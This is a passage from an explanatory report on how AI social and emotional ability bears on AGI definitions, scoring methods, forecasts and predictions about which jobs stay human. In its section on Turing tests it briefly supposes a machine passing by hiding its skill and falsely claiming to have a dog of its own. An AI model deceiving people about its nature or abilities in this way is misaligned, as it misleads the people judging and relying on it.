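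Nobody can yet place an AI on this scale with much confidence, because good tests are missing. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas with large gaps in testing, and they warn that AI systems may already have seen the questions in public tests. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement, named social cognition as one of the five abilities with the largest shortage of tests and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests across all five.

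Even with good tests, someone would have to combine the results for persuasion, reading faces and other social skills into one score. The simplest method is to pool them, but then a high score in negotiation could hide an inability to tell sadness from disgust.

### Two points out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-known version of the hierarchy of human abilities described at the start of this report. An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten broad abilities, and it counts as AGI if it scores all 100.

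Social ability isn't one of the ten. Theory of mind is part of "on-the-spot reasoning" and is worth 2 points. In the sample question, Mary takes a can of crisps from the shelf to the cashier, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The AI has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. On theory of mind, GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 2.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that other interpersonal skills are spread across the framework, with cognitive empathy under commonsense knowledge (2 points) and the recognition of emotion in faces under visual perception (4 points). These two categories and theory of mind are worth 8 points in total, and much of what they contain has nothing to do with people. An AI could therefore score above 90 even if it were very bad at understanding people.

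GPT-4 received full marks for commonsense, but the sample questions in that category are about what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread. The score is therefore weak evidence that a model from 2023 already had as much cognitive empathy as the definition requires. GPT-5's full marks for theory of mind are also a poor guide to how it treats someone who is upset, since its dialogue rankings were low in Lv and colleagues' test.

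The low weight is partly a result of which abilities Hendrycks and colleagues chose to count as broad. MacCann and colleagues argued that emotional intelligence is a broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had added it as an eleventh and weighted all eleven equally, it would have been worth about 9 points. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

GPT-5's total was 57, and its worst result was 0 out of 10 for storing new long-term memories. This weakness is social as well as intellectual, because a friend who forgot every conversation by the next morning would give poor support during a divorce, however kind he was each evening. Developers can partly make up for it by giving the model notes from earlier chats. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds mask the weakness, though the user may not mind if the notes are good.

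### Level 2 or 3 on every scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine scales and doesn't combine them. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything that people can do in the area the scale covers (level 5).

The published ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. Social interaction was at level 2, the same as problem solving, metacognition and robotics, so AI did not seem weaker with people than at solving problems. Language, creativity, vision and knowledge were at level 3.

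The OECD's experts built each scale by putting the steps AI had already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, which they say is why every rating came out at 2 or 3. A level 2 on one scale needn't represent the same amount of ability as a level 2 on another, so the ratings don't show that AI was equally good at solving problems and dealing with people.

The social scale also rewards things that a chatbot doesn't have. GPT-4o reached level 2 because of its strong memory for social information, but it was marked down for its limited social perception and for having no body or sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO reached the same level because it has a body and a basic identity, though it is much worse at solving problems. The description of level 3 on the language scale includes "social reasoning", so a model that writes perceptive letters to the bereaved would get some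 of the credit under language.

These ratings are too old to settle how AI compares with people now. They predate most of the rise in mathematics scores described earlier, and the experts based the low rating for problem solving partly on how often language models made things up. The OECD plans to use its next edition to review agents released in 2025.

### A brilliant system that is bad with people

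If an AI reached the 99th percentile on nine of DeepMind's ten faculties and the 30th on social cognition, it would reason, remember and plan better than almost anyone, but seven in ten adults would outperform it on social cognition.

The AI's average is (9 × 99 + 30) / 10 = 92.1. Someone who saw only that number could assume that the AI was excellent at everything. The average also isn't the AI's percentile for overall ability, which would probably be well above the 92nd because very few people are at the 99th percentile on nine separate abilities.

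The AI easily passes the rule "better than most people at most abilities", since it beats nearly everyone at nine of the ten, but it fails "above the median on all ten" because its score of 30 on the other ability is below the median of 50. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations. They also say lagging behind people on one faculty would be enough to show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence.

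Some researchers have looked for a score that falls more sharply when one ability is weak. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system could earn 9 points for its speed while being unable to remember anything new. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the weights equal but changes the kind of average. His formula for *n* scores *s* is:

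((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which for the AI above is 10 / (9/99 + 1/30) = 80.5. As *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

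The table applies each method to the same AI, and then to one that is at the 1st percentile for social cognition.

| Method | Social cognition at the 30th percentile | Social cognition at the 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 92.1 | 89.2 |
| Geometric mean | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 80.5 | 9.2 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 1 |

The ordinary average is almost the same for an AI that is somewhat awkward and one that is worse with people than 99 adults in 100. The harmonic mean separates them widely, but it still gives the awkward AI a fairly high 80.5. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives the awkward AI about 87. The same method cuts GPT-5's score to 24%, mostly because of its zero for memory. A complete failure therefore lowers the score much more than a moderate weakness does, which seems right for memory but may be too lenient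 for social ability if the AI is going to run a school.

The seriousness of a social weakness depends on what the AI is for, so none of these formulas can determine it. A moderate weakness would matter very little in a system that checks proofs. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total, and Burnell and colleagues don't calculate a total.

Most people would fail the strict rule. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Stronger correlations would raise that proportion, but it would still be small. An AI that passes the rule is therefore more evenly capable than nearly everyone it was tested against, so "human-level" understates its ability.

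One reason to be stricter with machines, though, is that copies of an AI share its weaknesses. A hospital can employ a blunt surgeon because a gentler colleague can talk to the family, but a thousand copies of a blunt AI would all be blunt. The hospital could keep some human staff or buy a second AI for those conversations, but then the first AI wouldn't be doing the whole range of human work, which is what "general" is supposed to mean.

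### The strictest forecast

Forecasters face the same choice between "most" and "all", and their definitions often hide it in the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events. For this survey, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

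- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as paying people for the same work.

The word "every" makes this very demanding. Psychotherapy is mainly non-physical and consists mostly of understanding and responding to a distressed person. An AI would have to do this better than about nine therapists in ten, so a serious social weakness would prevent it from counting as AGI even if it had replaced every programmer and tax lawyer. The AI at the 30th percentile would almost certainly not count as AGI.

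The 90% allowance helps an AI with poor emotional skills only in jobs where emotional work is a small part. An accountant occasionally has to tell a client that the family business is insolvent, and an AI could handle that conversation badly and still qualify on the rest of the job. Nursing and childcare probably count as physical work, so the definition may leave out some of the jobs where people most value care.

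It is also unclear what would count as outperforming a therapist. The experiments with labels showed that people can value the same kind of reply less when they think a machine wrote it. If patients did worse with an AI only because they knew it was an AI, some panelists might say it hadn't outperformed the therapist, while others might have no doubt about its skill. Their opinions matter because the survey asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

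The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until some years later. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.

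A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, the first year a commercial AI beats top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but an AI could fail at therapy and still meet this definition if therapy and similar work made up a small share of those tasks. The two definitions could easily produce dates many years apart if social skills lagged.

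The survey also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. These tasks require almost no social ability. The experts therefore expect a gap of about two decades between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do every desk job well. Doubts about how AI will deal with people may explain some of that gap, but how much can't be determined from the dates alone, because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition also requires low costs and mastery of every profession.

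### Passing for human

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. Both include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine without seeing them and try to tell which is which.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first AGI be first developed and demonstrated* explains that a single system must meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily satisfy. One is to reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a contest that no longer runs. A forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, argues that this is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

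The harder question is about the first "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the full conditions. One system must do all of the following:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
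3. Score at least 75% on every subject in a large set of knowledge questions, and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

Only the Turing test involves social ability, but a hostile judge could test that ability quite hard in two hours. She might mention that her dog died this morning and see whether the sympathy sounds impersonal. She might ask the same question five times, since most people would get annoyed, or tell a joke at the other participant's expense. An hour later, she could mention the dog again in passing and see whether the reply reflects why she brought it up.

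Still, this tests whether a machine seems human, which is different from being good with people. Plenty of people respond clumsily to news of a dead dog, so a machine could be clumsy too without giving itself away. It might have to hide some of its skill, because a participant who was always patient and never lost for words would look suspicious. It can also pass by falsely claiming to have a dog of its own. The AI at the 30th percentile for social cognition might do well enough if its mistakes were ones that people make, because three in ten adults are no better.

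The question can also resolve without anyone running the test, if the developers credibly state that their system meets the conditions or a majority of a three-person committee decides that it does. How strictly the social requirement is applied therefore depends on the judgment of the developers or the committee.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers organisation, says the definition may be too strict because robotics is behind other fields. It may also be too easy to meet, because an AI could satisfy every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Much of what the definition leaves out is social. For instance, it doesn't require the AI to manage a team, calm an angry customer or notice that a colleague is about to resign.

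### Which dates would move?

As of October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The ranges were wide, from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

| Forecast | Median date | What it requires of social ability | Effect of a long social lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Beating strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Large delay |
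| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2027 | Passing a Turing test | Delay if judges notice the weakness |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2030 | Passing a two-hour Turing test | Delay only if robotics is ready first |

When a definition requires an AI to meet several conditions, the date depends on which condition is met last. Suppose robots could build the model car in 2030 and AI could pass the two-hour Turing test in 2028. If slower progress in social ability delayed passing the test by one year, the date would still be 2030. A four-year delay would move it to 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has no robotics condition and includes many jobs that depend on dealing with people, so social ability is much more likely to delay the date under that definition.

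Social and emotional ability would make little difference under definitions based on "most". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares predictions of when AI will do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people. If emotional work makes up a fifth of that labour, AI could reach the threshold without doing any of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reported in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. An AI at the 30th percentile of social ability could fit that description, because "almost all things" allows for exceptions.

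This is one reason it is risky to compare forecasts by date alone. The Metaculus forecast for general AI is about twenty years earlier than the experts' median, but the two groups were answering different questions. 80,000 Hours also notes that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, which may make them expect general AI sooner.

Forecasts also change a lot while the definitions stay the same. Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on Metaculus. Its median forecast was October 2027 in October 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 in October 2026. Over the same period, the forecast for general AI moved from June 2033 to February 2033 and then to November 2030. That second change, between June and October 2026, was more than two years, which is as long a lag as many people would allow for social skills.

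All these dates already include the forecasters' guesses about how soon AI will be good with people. Someone who expects AI therapists to be mediocre until 2045 presumably allowed for that when answering the Forecasting Research Institute. Evidence of a social weakness should therefore push a forecast later only if the weakness is worse than the forecaster expected. Researchers could measure how much social ability adds to the wait by asking the same people for two dates, one for AI that matches professionals in every desk job and one that leaves out jobs built around caring for or persuading others.

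## Have predictions that social skills would stay human held up?

Forecasters who said social skills would stay human were wrong about several of those skills, but people still do most of the jobs they called safe. AI can now persuade and console in writing, yet hospitals still employ nurses and schools still employ teachers. Their continued employment is weak evidence that AI can't do these jobs, because patients may prefer a person, the law may require one, or the employer may never have tried AI.

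Past employment data gave the forecasts some support. Chicago Booth's *How Much Should Facebook Pay You for Your Data?* describes research by David Deming of Harvard, who found that American labour devoted to tasks requiring social skills grew by 24% between 1980 and 2012. Employment grew weakly in jobs that needed little social skill, even if they needed a lot of mathematics. Deming suggested that computers had trouble with work that depends on negotiation, coordination and perceptiveness.

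### The 2013 forecast

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They thought that, with enough data, machines could already do almost anything except three kinds of task: handling objects in cluttered places, creative tasks, and social tasks such as negotiation, persuasion and care. They judged that jobs depending on these tasks were "unlikely to be substituted by computer capital over the next decade or two", a period ending between 2023 and 2033.

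They measured the social intelligence a job needs with four ratings from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations:

- Social perceptiveness: noticing how others react and understanding why.
- Negotiation: bringing people together and reconciling their differences.
- Persuasion: getting others to change their minds or behaviour.
- Assisting and caring for others: giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support.

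The first rating is close to cognitive empathy. The last one describes what a carer does, so a nurse's job would get the same rating whether or not she felt anything for her patients.

Frey and Osborne calculated the risk to each occupation in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks and a 0 if not.
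2. They described every occupation with nine ratings, the four above and five for dexterity, cramped workspaces and creativity.
3. An algorithm learned from the 70 examples how the ratings related to the ones and zeros. It then gave each occupation a score, *f*.
4. They converted the score into a probability with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses, 1/(1 + e^−f), so a score of −2 gives about 12%.

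So the algorithm did not lower a job's risk by a fixed amount for needing social skill. If the jobs marked 0 tended to need a lot of persuasion, it would learn to give other jobs that needed persuasion a lower risk. Frey and Osborne expected a public relations specialist to be harder to replace than a dishwasher for this reason. But the algorithm placed telemarketers, who persuade people for a living, among the occupations at highest risk.

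The method could extend the researchers' opinions to hundreds of other jobs, but it couldn't test whether those opinions were right. If the researchers all underestimated in 2013 how soon a machine could hold a conversation, the probabilities would contain the same mistake.

Frey and Osborne underestimated how well computers would handle social tasks. "Even simplified versions of typical social tasks prove difficult for computers", they wrote, giving the example of conversation in plain text. They pointed out that chatbots kept failing to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize that they were human, and blamed the large amount of common sense that people have but can't easily put into words. Language models have since learned much of this common sense from ordinary writing. Persuasion was one of the four social skills Frey and Osborne considered, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,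 AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters at it using only text.

### Remote work and work in the room

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne revised their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They now thought AI might replace people in many social tasks that don't require meeting anyone in person. Their new rule was that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated".

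They still expected in-person work to resist automation, because language models have no bodies and people build trust by meeting. By this reasoning, a therapist who sees her clients by video is more exposed to automation than a colleague who sees them in an office. Both need to understand their clients equally well, so the colleague is protected by being in the room, not by having more emotional intelligence. The revised barrier is therefore quite different from the original one, although many of the same jobs are hard to automate under both.

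Frey and Osborne offer little evidence for the new barrier. They cite research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and suggest that personal relationships help. They also note that venture capitalists who had to work remotely during the pandemic relied more on people they already knew. These examples suggest that trust between people is valuable, but neither tested whether people would trust a machine.

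Frey and Osborne also distinguished brief transactions from long relationships. Amazon gave its biggest suppliers, such as Nestlé, a human account manager and used AI to bargain over smaller contracts. Frey and Osborne expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to "vanish", though they gave no date. They thought companies would keep people in charge of their most valuable customers, partly because language models make things up. That is a problem of reliability, since even a perfectly tactful system could lose a customer by inventing a refund policy.

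Two of their other claims have not held up well. They suspected that language models were already near the limit of their abilities, but the mathematics scores described earlier rose enormously afterwards. They also wrote that the models "compete with average human talent rather than with superstars", which the debating results contradict, at least for short written arguments. Their claim about in-person work has hardly been tested, because nearly all the experiments on AI's empathy and persuasion used text.

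Frey and Osborne also warn against judging a job by the share of its current tasks that a machine could do. Lamplighters lost their work after cities installed electric lights, which at first had to be switched on one by one and later were controlled from a substation. This didn't require a machine that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Social jobs can disappear in the same way. A bank that moves its customers to an app needs fewer tellers, even if the app can't chat as pleasantly as they do.

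### Kurzweil, Lee and Hassabis

In 2013, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the opposite of what Frey and Osborne had forecast. He told *Wired* that computers would match people by 2029 in emotional intelligence as well as logic. That included getting a joke, being loving and understanding emotion, which he considered the most complicated thing people do.

His deadline is still three years away. He was closer than Frey and Osborne on written conversation, and AI's scores on tests of understanding emotions make that part of his forecast look plausible. Those scores don't show that AI is capable of "being loving", because that implies empathic concern.

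Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that work requiring compassion would stay human. In medicine, he imagined AI making the diagnosis while a new kind of caregiver explained it, comforted the patient and visited her at home. Raters now usually find AI's written replies more empathic than doctors', so in writing, at least, AI can seem to supply both medical knowledge and warmth. Lee also based his prediction on people wanting love from other people, and better replies don't refute that.

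Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that he could imagine an AI diagnosing patients as a doctor does. But he didn't think people would want a robot as their nurse, because of the human empathy involved in nursing.

This is a prediction about what patients want, so a more capable robot wouldn't necessarily disprove it. It is also hard to check at present, because nurses lift, wash and turn people who are in pain, and hospitals can't buy a robot that does all this safely. Their continued reliance on human nurses is weak evidence that patients would turn down a good machine. The contrast is also unfair to doctors, since a woman hearing that her cancer has returned may want a human doctor for the same reason she wants a human nurse.

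### The gap between AI and a job

In May 2026, the OECD (2026) published a newer way to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its AI exposure measure compares the abilities an occupation needs with those AI has, using the nine scales described in the previous section. The scales cover physical abilities, such as handling objects, as well as mental and social ones. A low "AI Capability Gap" means AI is close to having the abilities the job requires.

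The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlines a method for comparing AI's current level on each scale with the level an occupation requires. People who know an occupation judge its requirements, and researchers use AI and statistics to extend those judgements to about 900 occupations. For example, the OECD tentatively judged that adapting lessons to pupils' different needs takes level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. In the November 2024 ratings, AI was at level 3 in language and level 2 in both social interaction and problem solving, so its largest shortfall was in social interaction, at three levels.

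Two press reports, InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026), give the results for broad groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Community and social service | 6.4 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Arts, sport and media | 4.2 |
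| Sales | 2.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |

The table is consistent with the idea that social skills protect a job, because social workers and counsellors are at the top and filing clerks are at the bottom, but the totals don't show how much of the gap is social. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the measure a "total gap index", which suggests that it adds up the shortfalls on the nine scales. If it does, and if AI is still at level 2 for social interaction, that scale can add at most three points (5 − 2), so at least 3.4 of the 6.4 points for community and social service would come from other abilities. Different weights or newer ratings would change the split.

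Individual occupations also suggest that abilities other than social skills matter a lot. According to InvestmentNews, the most protected workers include psychiatrists, but also ophthalmologists, anaesthetists and firefighters, whose work takes steady hands or physical courage. Sales work involves constant contact with people but has a low gap, which fits AI's success at persuasion. The safest social skills seem to be those that come with responsibility for someone, as when a social worker decides whether a child can stay at home.

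Care work can also score low on exposure mainly because it is physical. A chatbot can't help an old man out of the bath, even if it understands his embarrassment. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) rates 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much of the work generative AI can do or help with. Home health aides score 1.14, much closer to carpenters at 0.80 than to software developers at 3.10. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, likewise groups health care and elder care with farming and construction, as sectors with a lot of physical work that may be less exposed to AI.

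Frey and Osborne's estimates had put software engineers at low risk too, but the developers' score shows that their work, which is largely reasoning, has become highly exposed. Hands-on care, which Frey and Osborne also thought safe, has not. This difference would be expected if AI reasoned well and cared badly, but also if it were only unable to do physical work.

### Exposure is not replacement

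These scores don't forecast job losses. Merola, Ernst and colleagues explain in *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief for the International Labour Organization, that exposure measures can indicate where jobs may change but can't predict who will be displaced. The brief found care work less directly affected than office and analytical work, according to the Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026).

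A different OECD analysis tried to measure the risk of automation more directly by asking AI researchers how easily machines could take over about a hundred skills. CIOtrends' *AI přepisuje požadavky na dovednosti. Nabídka odborníků zatím nestíhá* reports that community and social services and management had the lowest risk. Managers were among the most exposed groups but also among the hardest to automate, since AI can draft a manager's reports without being able to run her team. Like the 2013 forecast, this analysis depends on experts' opinions, so it could repeat the same kind of error.

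Many employers also haven't started using AI. In Italy, 83.6% of firms with at least ten workers didn't use it in 2025, according to Il Foglio. A receptionist at one of those firms may keep her job simply because nobody there has tried using AI instead.

### What happened when organisations tried it

Customer service is the clearest test, because companies have strong reasons to cut its cost and much of it happens by text or telephone. Frey and Osborne report that in an early experiment, giving human agents an AI assistant raised their productivity by 14%, with novices gaining the most. Customers in that experiment still dealt with a person.

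Some companies that shifted customer service work to AI later kept or rehired human staff. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, because the bot hadn't reduced the demand on staff as the bank had expected.

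These reversals count against the prediction that call-centre jobs would soon vanish, but they aren't clear evidence that AI lacked empathy. A caller may ask for a person because the bot was cold or because it couldn't find a missing payment, and the companies' statements don't distinguish between these reasons. Reversals may also be less common than they seem, because a company that quietly replaces its call centre with software gets less news coverage than one that has to apologise.

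In counselling, researchers at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot on about 200 adults and published the results in March 2025. Participants with depression who used it for four weeks saw their symptoms fall by about half on average, a larger improvement than in people on a waiting list. This is much better evidence than ratings of single replies, because the trial measured what happened to the people who received help. But doing better than a waiting list is a weak test, and the trial did not compare Therabot with human therapists. It also did not test the chatbot unsupervised, since staff watched the conversations so that they could step in if someone was in danger.

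In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school pupils had six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot, and their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils who didn't attend. Teachers ran the sessions, and the pupils also got extra hours of lessons, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot would work without teachers. The trial is closer to a change the OECD thinks possible, where AI reliably teaches and gives feedback while teachers spend more of their time mentoring, motivating and dealing with conflicts between pupils.

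### Ability, preference and law

A therapist could keep her job because AI is worse at it. For example, AI might miss that a client who jokes about his drinking is frightened, or forget what he said about his father in March. A better system could remove the therapist's advantage. The best way to find out whether one already has would be to run blind trials comparing clients' progress with AI and with therapists.

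She could also keep it because her clients want a person, as many participants did in the experiments on choosing between human and AI empathy. But clients' choices also depend on price and waiting times. A man who would choose a human therapist at equal cost may use a chatbot if the alternative is six months on a waiting list.

The third possibility is that the law reserves the work for people. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed professionals can still use it for administrative work. A company couldn't sell a chatbot as therapy there even if it outperformed every therapist in the state. In September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution, presented by Karamanli, that would ask governments to prevent employers from dismissing anyone solely on an automated decision.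 Under such a rule, a clumsy manager would still have a part in the decision even if a machine could make it more fairly and explain it more kindly.

A law can reserve work for humans because AI does it unsafely or because people think a human should do it. Safer chatbots would weaken the case for the Illinois ban if legislators acted because chatbots gave dangerous advice, but better chatbots would make no difference if legislators acted because they think a distressed person should have another human being to turn to. The OECD separates its ratings of AI capability from the question of "whether the society wants AI to ever carry out a particular task".

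Anyone scoring the 2013 forecast when it ends in 2033 will also need to separate these reasons. If people still do most therapy then because clients prefer human therapists or the law requires them, Frey and Osborne will have correctly predicted that the job would stay human, but for the wrong reason.
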